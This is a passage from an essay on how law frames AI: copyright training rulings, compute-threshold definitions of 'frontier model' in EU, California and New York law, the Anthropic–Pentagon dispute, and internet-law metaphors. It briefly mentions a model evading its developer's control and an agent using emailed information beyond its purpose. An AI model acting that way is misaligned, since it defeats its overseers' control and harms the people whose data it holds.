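| Ruling | Is there a copy in the model? | Courts that must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Alsup assumed so | None |
| *Kadrey* | Chhabria did not need to decide | None |
| *Ross* | Not the issue, since the copying was in the training memos | Federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Yes, of nine song lyrics | None |
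| *Getty v. Stability AI* | No | Lower courts in England and Wales |

Later panels of the Third Circuit must also follow *Ross* unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. But only its treatment of fair use and headnotes binds them. The panel did not have to decide anything about generative AI, so a trial judge in Delaware with a chatbot case can rule either way on that question. Judges in California answer to the Ninth Circuit and can disregard *Ross*, just as Chhabria disregarded *Bartz*. His case was not a class action, so his ruling settled the training claims of only thirteen people.

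The Munich judges were applying an EU directive, so the EU's Court of Justice could eventually decide what counts as a reproduction for all member states. Its ruling would not bind the English courts, where Getty's appeal goes to the Court of Appeal.

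## "Frontier" AI in legislation and policy

The copyright judges had to decide what a company had done with particular books. A legislature that wants to regulate the models themselves has to say which models it means, and people describe AI in a great many ways. Matthijs Maas counted 55 comparisons in his survey for the Institute for Law & AI. He sorted them into five groups, by whether they concern:

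- what AI is (a brain, a black box, a product)
- how it works (an agent, autocomplete on steroids)
- how people stand in relation to it (a tool, an animal, a frontier)
- what people use it for (a therapist, a weapon, the new electricity)
- what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk)

Each comparison draws policymakers' attention to different issues. Comparing AI to a product makes product safety law the obvious response, but Maas thinks this may not be enough because such law doesn't cover risks that arise while a company is still developing a model. Comparing AI to an agent raises the problem economists study in employees, who may not do what their employer wants. Comparing it to electricity raises the question of who gains from its spread, and comparing it to nuclear weapons raises concerns about arms races and proliferation.

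These effects have limits. In a 2011 experiment by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, which Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than people who read about it as a "virus". But most people in both groups favoured those measures.

Maas warns mainly about comparisons that become entrenched, and he extends the warning to statutory definitions that look neutral. Legislators choose a term to stand for what worries them, and the technology then changes until the term no longer matches the worry. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it identified by speed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and in 1999 Apple advertised a desktop as one the government classified as a weapon.

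### From research papers to statutes

A frontier can be the leading edge of research or the edge of settled land, where the law is weak. The founders of the Electronic Frontier Foundation had the second meaning in mind in 1990. Maas finds some of both meanings in the term "frontier model", which suggests novelty, danger and opportunity, and perhaps also a wild space with little oversight.

The term spread in 2023. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which used the term for highly capable models that might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. That month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded the Frontier Model Forum. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which defined frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems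 that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reports that the term still has no agreed definition. Some definitions compare models with one another, some add a judgment about risk and some measure computation, while sceptics call the term hype.

American law now defines "frontier model" using a threshold from an October 2023 order by President Biden. The order required companies to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). It called these "dual-use foundation models", not frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

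California legislators combined the word "frontier" with the 10^26 figure. In 2024 they passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a rule aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he then convened a working group on frontier models, and its principles informed a lighter bill, SB 53. He signed that bill exactly a year after the veto. Its definition of a frontier model repeats the revoked order's phrase, "10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

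The word "frontier" had little legal effect here. SB 1047 imposed its duties on "covered models", and the duties in SB 53 would be the same under that name. But the word probably influenced the legislators' aims. They wrote that legislation was needed to "track the frontier" without burdening smaller companies behind it. They also adopted an industry practice. SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, as the leading companies were already doing. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can enforce.

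### Three definitions

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model | Frontier model |
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Can a model below the line count? | Yes, if the Commission designates it | No | No |
| Can a developer above the line argue its way out? | Yes | No | No |
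| Who can change the number? | European Commission | State legislature | State legislature |

Under the EU rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. This is close to the Seoul definition. Crossing the numerical threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that the model is not that capable. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

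In California, a compute threshold determines whether a general-purpose model counts as frontier. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database entry for the law, a frontier model is one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The heavier duties, including the framework, apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

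The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computation overall, including more than $5 million on one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, in a bill from the New York State Senate (2026), instead uses California's computation and revenue tests almost word for word, though it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

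### Llama 3.1 on both sides of the line

Meta released the largest version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold and 38 percent of the American one.

In the EU, the law therefore presumes that Llama 3.1 carries systemic risk. Meta must test it for dangerous behaviour, assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, even though anyone can download its weights. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. Meta could also argue to the Commission that Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, no longer matches the most advanced ones, which would be hard to dispute.

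Llama 3.1 is not a frontier model under California or New York law. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but the revenue test applies only to companies that have exceeded the computation threshold.

A company that builds on Llama 3.1 would face the same mismatch. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes on a provider's duties if modifying the model uses more than a third of the original training computation, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. California counts the original training and the modifications together, so the company would have to add more than 6.2 × 10^25 operations to pass the state's threshold.

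### How a number goes out of date

A number can mislead in the same way as a metaphor. Counting training operations draws attention to a model's size and away from how well the developer used the computation and how much more the model uses when it runs. The count is a good guide to capability only while these other factors stay roughly the same.

Training methods changed before SB 53 became law. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less computation to train than its predecessor, yet outperformed it on tasks such as coding. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. By Epoch's rough figures, new techniques allowed a model with $20 million of earlier training and $2 million of post-training to perform as well as one that would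 otherwise have needed $200 million of earlier training.

Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5 took about 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, OpenAI's best model that summer was not a frontier model under the law Newsom signed in September. But Epoch inferred the figure from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put GPT-4.5 over the law's threshold. Epoch also expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more computation again.

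*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^25, the European threshold, in a little over two years. At the fastest, this would happen in about seven months.

The threshold also becomes too broad over time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26, in February 2025, and projects that about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, most of the models that legally count as "frontier" would be far behind the actual frontier, but their developers would still have to file reports on them.

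Developers can also stay below the line without giving up capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists
- reusing components of other models
- expanding an existing model
- spending more computation when the model runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers

The last of these may matter most, because none of the three laws counts it. A system that works longer on each question might need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise need 10^26. The first version of New York's law covered another route, distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version leaves out distilled models.

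Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The best defence of them is that a company can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but can measure the model's abilities only once it exists. A crude test that people can apply in advance has some value if somebody keeps it current.

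### Who may update it

Article 51 requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it mentions better algorithms as one reason. The Commission can do this by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, so efficient training alone would not exempt a model like GPT-5. However, the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, although Epoch had counted 33 publicly known models above it by the middle of 2025.

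California's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature on the definitions. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, it must recommend whether to change them, considering federal and international standards and how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law applies to it. The legislators foresaw part of the problem, writing in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

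New York set up an office in its Department of Financial Services. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report with any updates it recommends. Unlike the Californian department, it can make rules, including new reporting requirements and any regulations needed to implement the act. This power would be a weak basis for changing the 10^26 threshold, because the legislature wrote that number into the act.

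### Categories that fit badly

Some critics think that legislators have put AI in the wrong category altogether, which a better numerical threshold would not fix. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an "analogy trap" and argues that the EU AI Act treats AI as a product that needs a safety assessment, as infrastructure within regulated industries, and as an intermediary that owes users information. The paper argues that the resulting rules overlap and conflict, and that none of them deals with the power AI systems have over what people know and do. It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and businesses.

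Overlapping categories are less of a problem than they suggest. A car is a product when its brakes fail, an asset when its owner is taxed and a weapon when someone drives it at a pedestrian, and lawyers can handle the overlap. Their own proposal is also an analogy, with states and companies, and it has a drawback. They say they do not mean legal personhood, but a company that wanted to blame its chatbot, as Air Canada did, would welcome the idea that the chatbot is an actor in its own right.

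Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the words from human psychology that they found throughout eleven official and private frameworks for AI agents. A European Commission report credits agents with "judgment calls", and guidance from New South Wales refers to their "memory". They reply that a language model predicts the next token and does not deliberate, and that "memory" usually means software copying stored text into the prompt. A regulator who believes in the agent's judgment will try to supervise that judgment, although the real controls are the permissions a developer gives the agent, such as whether it can write to a database.

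This is good advice about where to look, and it is also an argument against the thresholds. As Osmond and Jego point out, a very large model that only writes text can do less on its own than an older, smaller one with access to live systems. Their account of where the words came from is less convincing. They blame writers without technical training, but the standard engineering design they recommend regulators study is called ReAct, and the "Re" stands for "reason". Their argument also does not show that a model's choices are unimportant. An agent with permission to read someone's email to book a flight can use what it reads for other purposes without exceeding any permission.

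The catastrophic risks defined in SB 53 include a model's conduct, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". This wording was meant to avoid the question of what goes on inside a model. But these crimes depend on what the person intended, so a court applying the definition would have to imagine a human and decide what that human intended.

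### A supplier as a security risk

The comparison with strategic weapons has had the most direct effect on a single company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

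Congress wrote the laws on supply-chain risk mainly with sabotage in mind, such as a hidden back door in network equipment. The government's concern does not depend on suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. A developer can change how its model behaves, and a commander who relies on the model cannot have the supplier deciding during an operation what the model will do. On that view, Claude is part of a weapon, and Anthropic should no more decide how it is used than an arms manufacturer should choose targets.

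Anthropic's position makes sense if Claude is ordinary commercial software. Companies routinely license software on conditions, and a customer who dislikes the conditions can buy from someone else. Calling the supplier a security risk goes much further than refusing to buy, and it looks like punishment for stating the conditions in public.

Courts have accepted each view once. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that in August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

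That argument would apply to every developer that updates its own models, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. It is also in tension with the state laws. California and New York count a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that the developer must guard against, whereas the appeals court treated the developer's control as the danger. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

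## What the cases have in common and where they differ

It is too early to know how long courts will accept the comparison of Claude to a weapon, but the comparisons that lawyers made for the internet in the 1990s are old enough for us to measure how long they lasted. The table shows the number of years between the ruling, order or statute that established each framing and the first one that seriously narrowed or replaced it.

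| Framing | Who chose it | What fixed it | Years until narrowed or dropped | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer as a building (1984) | A House committee | A federal statute | 37 (*Van Buren*, 2021) | The same comparison, narrowed to gates that are up or down |
| Online service as a library, *Cubby* (1991) | A federal trial judge | A trial ruling | 6 (*Zeran*, 1997) | Immunity under Section 230 |
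| Online service as a newspaper, *Stratton Oakmont* (1995) | A New York trial judge, citing Prodigy's own publicity | A trial ruling | Under 1 (1996) | Section 230 |
| Cyberspace as a separate jurisdiction (1996) | Activists and law professors | Nothing | Never adopted | Ordinary territorial law |
| Interactive website as presence in a state, *Zippo* (1997) | A federal trial judge | A trial ruling | 3 (2000) | The older test of deliberate targeting |
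| Bookshop as a kind of publisher, *Zeran* (1997) | An appeals court, against Zeran's argument | A reading of a federal statute | Still standing after 29 | Nothing, though claimants now sue over product design |
| Internet as unlike radio, *Reno* (1997) | The Supreme Court | The Constitution | 28 (*Paxton*, 2025) | An easier test for age checks on sexual material |
| Server as land, *eBay* (2000) | A federal trial judge | A temporary order | 3 (*Hamidi*, 2003) | Proof of harm, and contracts |
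| Broadband as an information service (2002) | The FCC | An agency order | 13 (2015) | The telephone comparison |
| Broadband as a telephone line (2015) | The FCC | An agency order | 2 (2017) | The information service again |

The four framings that rested only on a trial judge's ruling each lasted six years or less, while the three that rested on a statute or the Constitution lasted at least 28. That is roughly what we would expect from knowing who can overrule whom, so it is little evidence about the comparisons themselves. Some of the dates are also debatable, since the Ninth Circuit had narrowed the building comparison for its own states by 2012 and judges were still citing *Zippo* in 2011.

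### Where a rule locked in

*Zeran* comes closest to passing all four tests for lock-in. Wilkinson's opinion relied on the claim that a bookseller is a kind of publisher, and the majority in Florida adopted that claim with little argument. The rule was made for bulletin boards and now covers algorithmic feeds. Justice Lewis's dissent in Florida shows that another reading was available. The main evidence against lock-in is *Barrett*, in which the California justices reconsidered the practical question and agreed with Wilkinson.

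The other cases fall short in different ways. The *Zippo* scale hardly affected the result even in *Zippo*. The comparison with land mattered in *eBay*, mostly for the remedy, but California's highest court rejected it within three years. After *Reno*, judges kept the rule and rechecked the facts behind it, which is how precedent is supposed to work. In *Brand X*, neither the car analogy nor the pizza analogy decided the case, because the Court deferred to the FCC. The classification of broadband may be locking in now, because the Sixth Circuit tied it to what the statute's words meant in 1996.

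A comparison also settles little by itself. In *Van Buren*, Barrett, writing for the majority, and Thomas, in dissent, both reasoned from entry to a place and reached opposite results. In *Bartz*, the plaintiffs and the judge both compared training to teaching a person to read and write, but disagreed about what followed.

### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With*, the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether a metaphor can change people's minds. They gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The crime figures were the same for everyone, but half the students read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and half that it was a virus "infecting" it. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 percent of the virus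 group. Most students said the statistics had influenced their answer, and only 15 named the metaphor.

Further online experiments narrowed down the cause. Changing a single word in the report still produced a gap, of 71 to 54 percent, but asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a neutral report produced none. When the metaphor opened the report, 40 percent of the beast group and 22 percent of the virus group wanted to know more about the police and prisons, but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next. If so, the first comparison in a new field of law has an advantage over a better one that arrives later.

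Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not repeat the result in four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English. They added a neutral version ("Crime is a problem") and also tested the report without phrases such as "defense systems" that might reinforce either metaphor. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, they scored answers from 0 for reform to 2 for enforcement, and the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version. In the two experiments that asked for opinions before and after the report, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whatever the wording.

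Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They blamed one of the five answers people could choose, developing neighbourhood watch programmes. Their 2011 sample had rated it as mildly enforcement-oriented, but a new sample in 2014 rated it as reform-oriented. When they reclassified that answer as reform, a small effect appeared in the data from Steen's largest experiment. Under the old classification, their new data combined with Steen's showed the opposite of the predicted effect, with the virus group looking tougher on crime.

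The finding is fragile because its direction depends on how one answer is labeled. Their next experiment is better evidence because it left that answer out and offered only street patrols or school reform. Among its 521 participants, 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group chose patrols. Party made much more difference than the metaphor, although the metaphor had mattered more in 2011. Patrols were the choice of 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats.

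Later results are similarly mixed. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, found the effect among 115 Germans, but only with a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. They also excluded the quarter of answers that combined reform and enforcement equally. Under the original scoring, the difference was not statistically significant. *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* reports that calling loan fraud an enemy or a virus did not significantly change support for policies against it. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on framing in general, found clear effects in about 30 percent of studies, none in 9 percent and mixed results in most of the rest.

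Two studies come closer to courts. Mohnke, Roos and Christmann (2023), in *Does metaphorical framing influence the decision-making process in a judicial conflict?*, asked 204 people to act as jurors in a dispute between a surrogate mother and the intended parents. The metaphor for surrogacy influenced some of their decisions, including one on a penalty fee. Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Internet*, studied real judges. The researchers wrote Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions and published a random selection of them. Judges then cited the decisions with published articles more often and described them much as the articles had. The experiment did not test metaphor, but it is good evidence that judges can adopt a convenient description in their opinions.

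Most of the participants in these experiments read one short text and did not have to explain their answers, whereas a judge reads briefs from both sides and must give reasons that a higher court can reject. An effect of seven or eight points could perhaps change the outcome of a case as close as *Hamidi*, but it is much too small to explain why judges almost everywhere followed *Zeran*.

### Commercial harm

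Fibbe (2004), in *Screen-scraping and Harmful Cybertrespass After Intel*, doubts that metaphors misled judges in the scraping cases. Fibbe was a litigator who had represented American Airlines against a scraper. He notes that judges on both sides of the question openly resisted comparisons, and that trespass law was unsettled enough to support either result. He thinks the judges were balancing interests, and that owners tended to win when the intruder did serious commercial harm.

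The early cases fit this well. Verio called its plan to collect Register.com's customer details "Project Henhouse", and the judge who stopped it counted Register.com's lost sales as harm. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Explorica* (2001), former employees of a tour company used a scraper to collect its prices and undercut them. An appeals court upheld an order against them under the CFAA because they had used confidential information to build the scraper. Ticketmaster failed to get an order against a rival that sent buyers to Ticketmaster's own site to pay. Intel lost its case against Hamidi, who was not selling anything.

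Fibbe's theory does worse on cases decided after 2004, which are a fairer test because he could not have fitted it to them. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the CFAA, although hiQ was building a business on LinkedIn's data. X lost its first round against Bright Data, which was selling posts from X, and did better only after alleging strain on its servers. Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity but lost it on appeal. Commercial harm may still explain why owners persist until some claim succeeds, as LinkedIn's contract claim eventually did. But commercial harm is also a broad idea, since almost any company that sues can describe a commercial loss.

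Hricik, speaking at the same 2003 symposium, searched a legal database for texts that used "analogy or metaphor" in the same sentence as "Internet" and found 26 cases and 700 law review articles. He concluded that metaphors influence judges, but that judges regularly look past them to how the internet works. One opinion he quoted compared the internet to a highway, a shopping mall and a telephone system, each for a different feature, so the judge was probably not bound by any one comparison.

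His search is biased, however, because it finds only judges who noticed that they were using a comparison, whereas the students in the crime experiment were influenced mostly without noticing. An opinion that simply calls a website a place and reasons from there would never appear in his 26. Hricik was also giving a dinner speech, not presenting a study. He worried that judges too often treat the internet as no different from what came before, instead of asking what policy a rule would serve.

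### Interests, wording and precedent

Companies and officials often chose the comparison that suited them, most clearly in the FCC's changing classification of broadband. AOL also benefited from being a repeat defendant in Section 230 cases. But wealth did not reliably predict who won. Intel lost to a former employee, and LinkedIn could not use the CFAA to stop the much smaller hiQ. The parties' interests explain which comparisons reached a judge better than they explain which ones the judge accepted.

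Statutory wording, rather than metaphor, explains part of the doctrine. Wilkinson had to interpret "publisher" whether or not he agreed with the bookshop comparison. But the word was in the statute because Cox and Wyden were answering Ain, who had compared Prodigy to a newspaper. This is the best evidence that a metaphor caused any of the doctrine. Congress rejected Ain's comparison but kept its vocabulary, which judges have argued over ever since.

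Precedent explains why a rule lasts better than it explains why judges chose it. Economists call a process path-dependent when early choices make it hard to change course later. Changing a legal rule is hard partly because people arrange their businesses around it. A court that departs from the others may also attract lawsuits from everywhere, which worried the justices in *Barrett*. And once judges dismiss a kind of claim at the start, the cases no longer produce the evidence that might show the rule to be wrong. All of this would apply equally to a rule that judges chose for no good reason.

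Path dependence also occurs outside the courts. The US military spent more than a decade describing cyberspace as another domain of war, like land, sea, air and space. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this framing supported the creation of US Cyber Command, and an organization with a budget and staff has reasons to keep the framing that justified it.

### England, Europe and Australia

Other countries applied different rules to the same technology. The closest match to Zeran's case comes from England. In January 1997 someone posted a forged message in Laurence Godfrey's name to a newsgroup about Thailand. Godfrey told Demon, an internet provider that carried the newsgroup, about the message, but Demon left it up until it expired about ten days later.

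Godfrey won the main legal argument in *Godfrey v. Demon Internet Limited* (1999), where Mr Justice Morland of the High Court of Justice held that Demon published the message whenever a customer opened it. Lawyers had cited American cases, but he warned that the First Amendment had made American libel law diverge from English law. In England, for example, a defendant who claims to have spread a libel innocently has to prove it.

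Parliament had also used the word "publisher" in the defence it passed for such companies in 1996, the same year as Section 230. *Judge & Jury?*, a paper on the case, explains that the English Act gave the word a special meaning, under which Demon was not a publisher. Demon lost the defence anyway because it had known about the message and done nothing. So the word alone did not produce the American result. Congress, unlike Parliament, did not define "publisher" or make the defence depend on knowledge.

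The European Union chose a notice-based rule in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. A company that hosts other people's content is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, provided it removes the content promptly once it finds out. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept that rule and added procedures, such as a duty to give reasons for removing a post. It also addresses the problem Congress took up after *Stratton Oakmont*, by providing that a company does not lose its protection merely for looking for illegal content in good faith.

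The European rule resembles the old bookshop rule, but it sorts companies by what they do: transmitting, caching or hosting. It has lasted 26 years, nearly as long as *Zeran*, which suggests that Section 230 has lasted more because it is legislation than because of any analogy. The European rule shares the weakness Wilkinson identified, because deleting a post is safer for a company than keeping it.

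In Australia the dispute was about where publication happens. Joseph Gutnick, a Melbourne businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones over an article in its magazine *Barron's*, which was also online. Dow Jones argued it had published the article in New Jersey, where it loaded the text onto its servers. PBS (2002) reported that nearly 1,700 people in Australia subscribed to the site, and that more than 18 media companies, including CNN and the *Guardian*, supported Dow Jones's appeal.

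In *Dow Jones & Company Inc v Gutnick* (2002), the High Court of Australia ruled against the publisher, holding that publication happens where a reader downloads the text. Justice Callinan compared going online to buying a newspaper. Ain had compared Prodigy to a newspaper to hold it responsible for its users' words, whereas Callinan used the comparison to explain why a publisher must accept the law of the places where people read it. 5RB, a group of media barristers, found the outcome unsurprising because the court had applied ordinary principles of defamation.

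*Gutnick* comes close to the position in *Inset*, under which anyone who puts up a website can be sued wherever people can read it. American judges backed away from that position partly because their Constitution protects defendants from distant courts. The Australian judges had no such limit, although Gutnick claimed only for the damage to his reputation in Victoria, his home state. In both Australia and England, existing law explains more of the result than the metaphors for the internet do, though three legal systems that also differ in many other ways are too few to prove this.

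### From cyberlaw to robots

The law professor Ryan Calo has asked what this history offers the law of robots. The title of *A horse of a different color* (Robohub, 2014), an extract from his *Slate* article, recalls Easterbrook's law of the horse. Calo wrote that the internet had unsettled the law because it differed from earlier technologies such as computers and telephones. After twenty years, legislatures or courts had dealt with many of the early questions, and even in disputes like net neutrality people at least knew the main arguments. By then the companies that had built the internet were buying robotics firms, and states were issuing licence plates to driverless cars.

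Calo advises starting with what is distinctive about the new technology. He identified three such features in robots. They have bodies and can injure people, they behave in useful ways that their designers did not foresee, and people react to them as if they were alive. O'Connor used much the same method when she considered zoning in *Reno*. The method also addresses Hricik's worry, because a judge who uses it must look for differences before borrowing a rule.

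Calo was writing about machines with bodies, and only part of his list fits a chatbot. Sewell Setzer's attachment to a fictional character is a clear case of a person responding to software as if it were alive. But a chatbot cannot strike anyone, and the harm comes through what people believe and do after reading its words. Courts have long treated that kind of harm differently from a blow, as the mushroom case shows.

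Timing is a more serious objection. Calo could look back on twenty years of cases about a network whose basic design had changed fairly slowly. A legal definition of a frontier model may be out of date within a year or two, so a lawyer who waits to learn which features of AI will last may wait too long. Easterbrook's objection also applies, because general rules may be enough for many disputes, and legislators can add new ones, such as California's AB 316, without deciding what AI resembles.

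Many of the internet cases are now also precedents in AI disputes. Reddit's trespass claim against Anthropic follows *eBay*, and Judge Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* when she ruled against Perplexity. In 1991 Leisure had no earlier online libel case to follow, so he compared CompuServe to a library. A judge with an AI case today has thirty years of internet rulings to choose from, and must decide whether a comparison made for a bulletin board or an auction site still fits.
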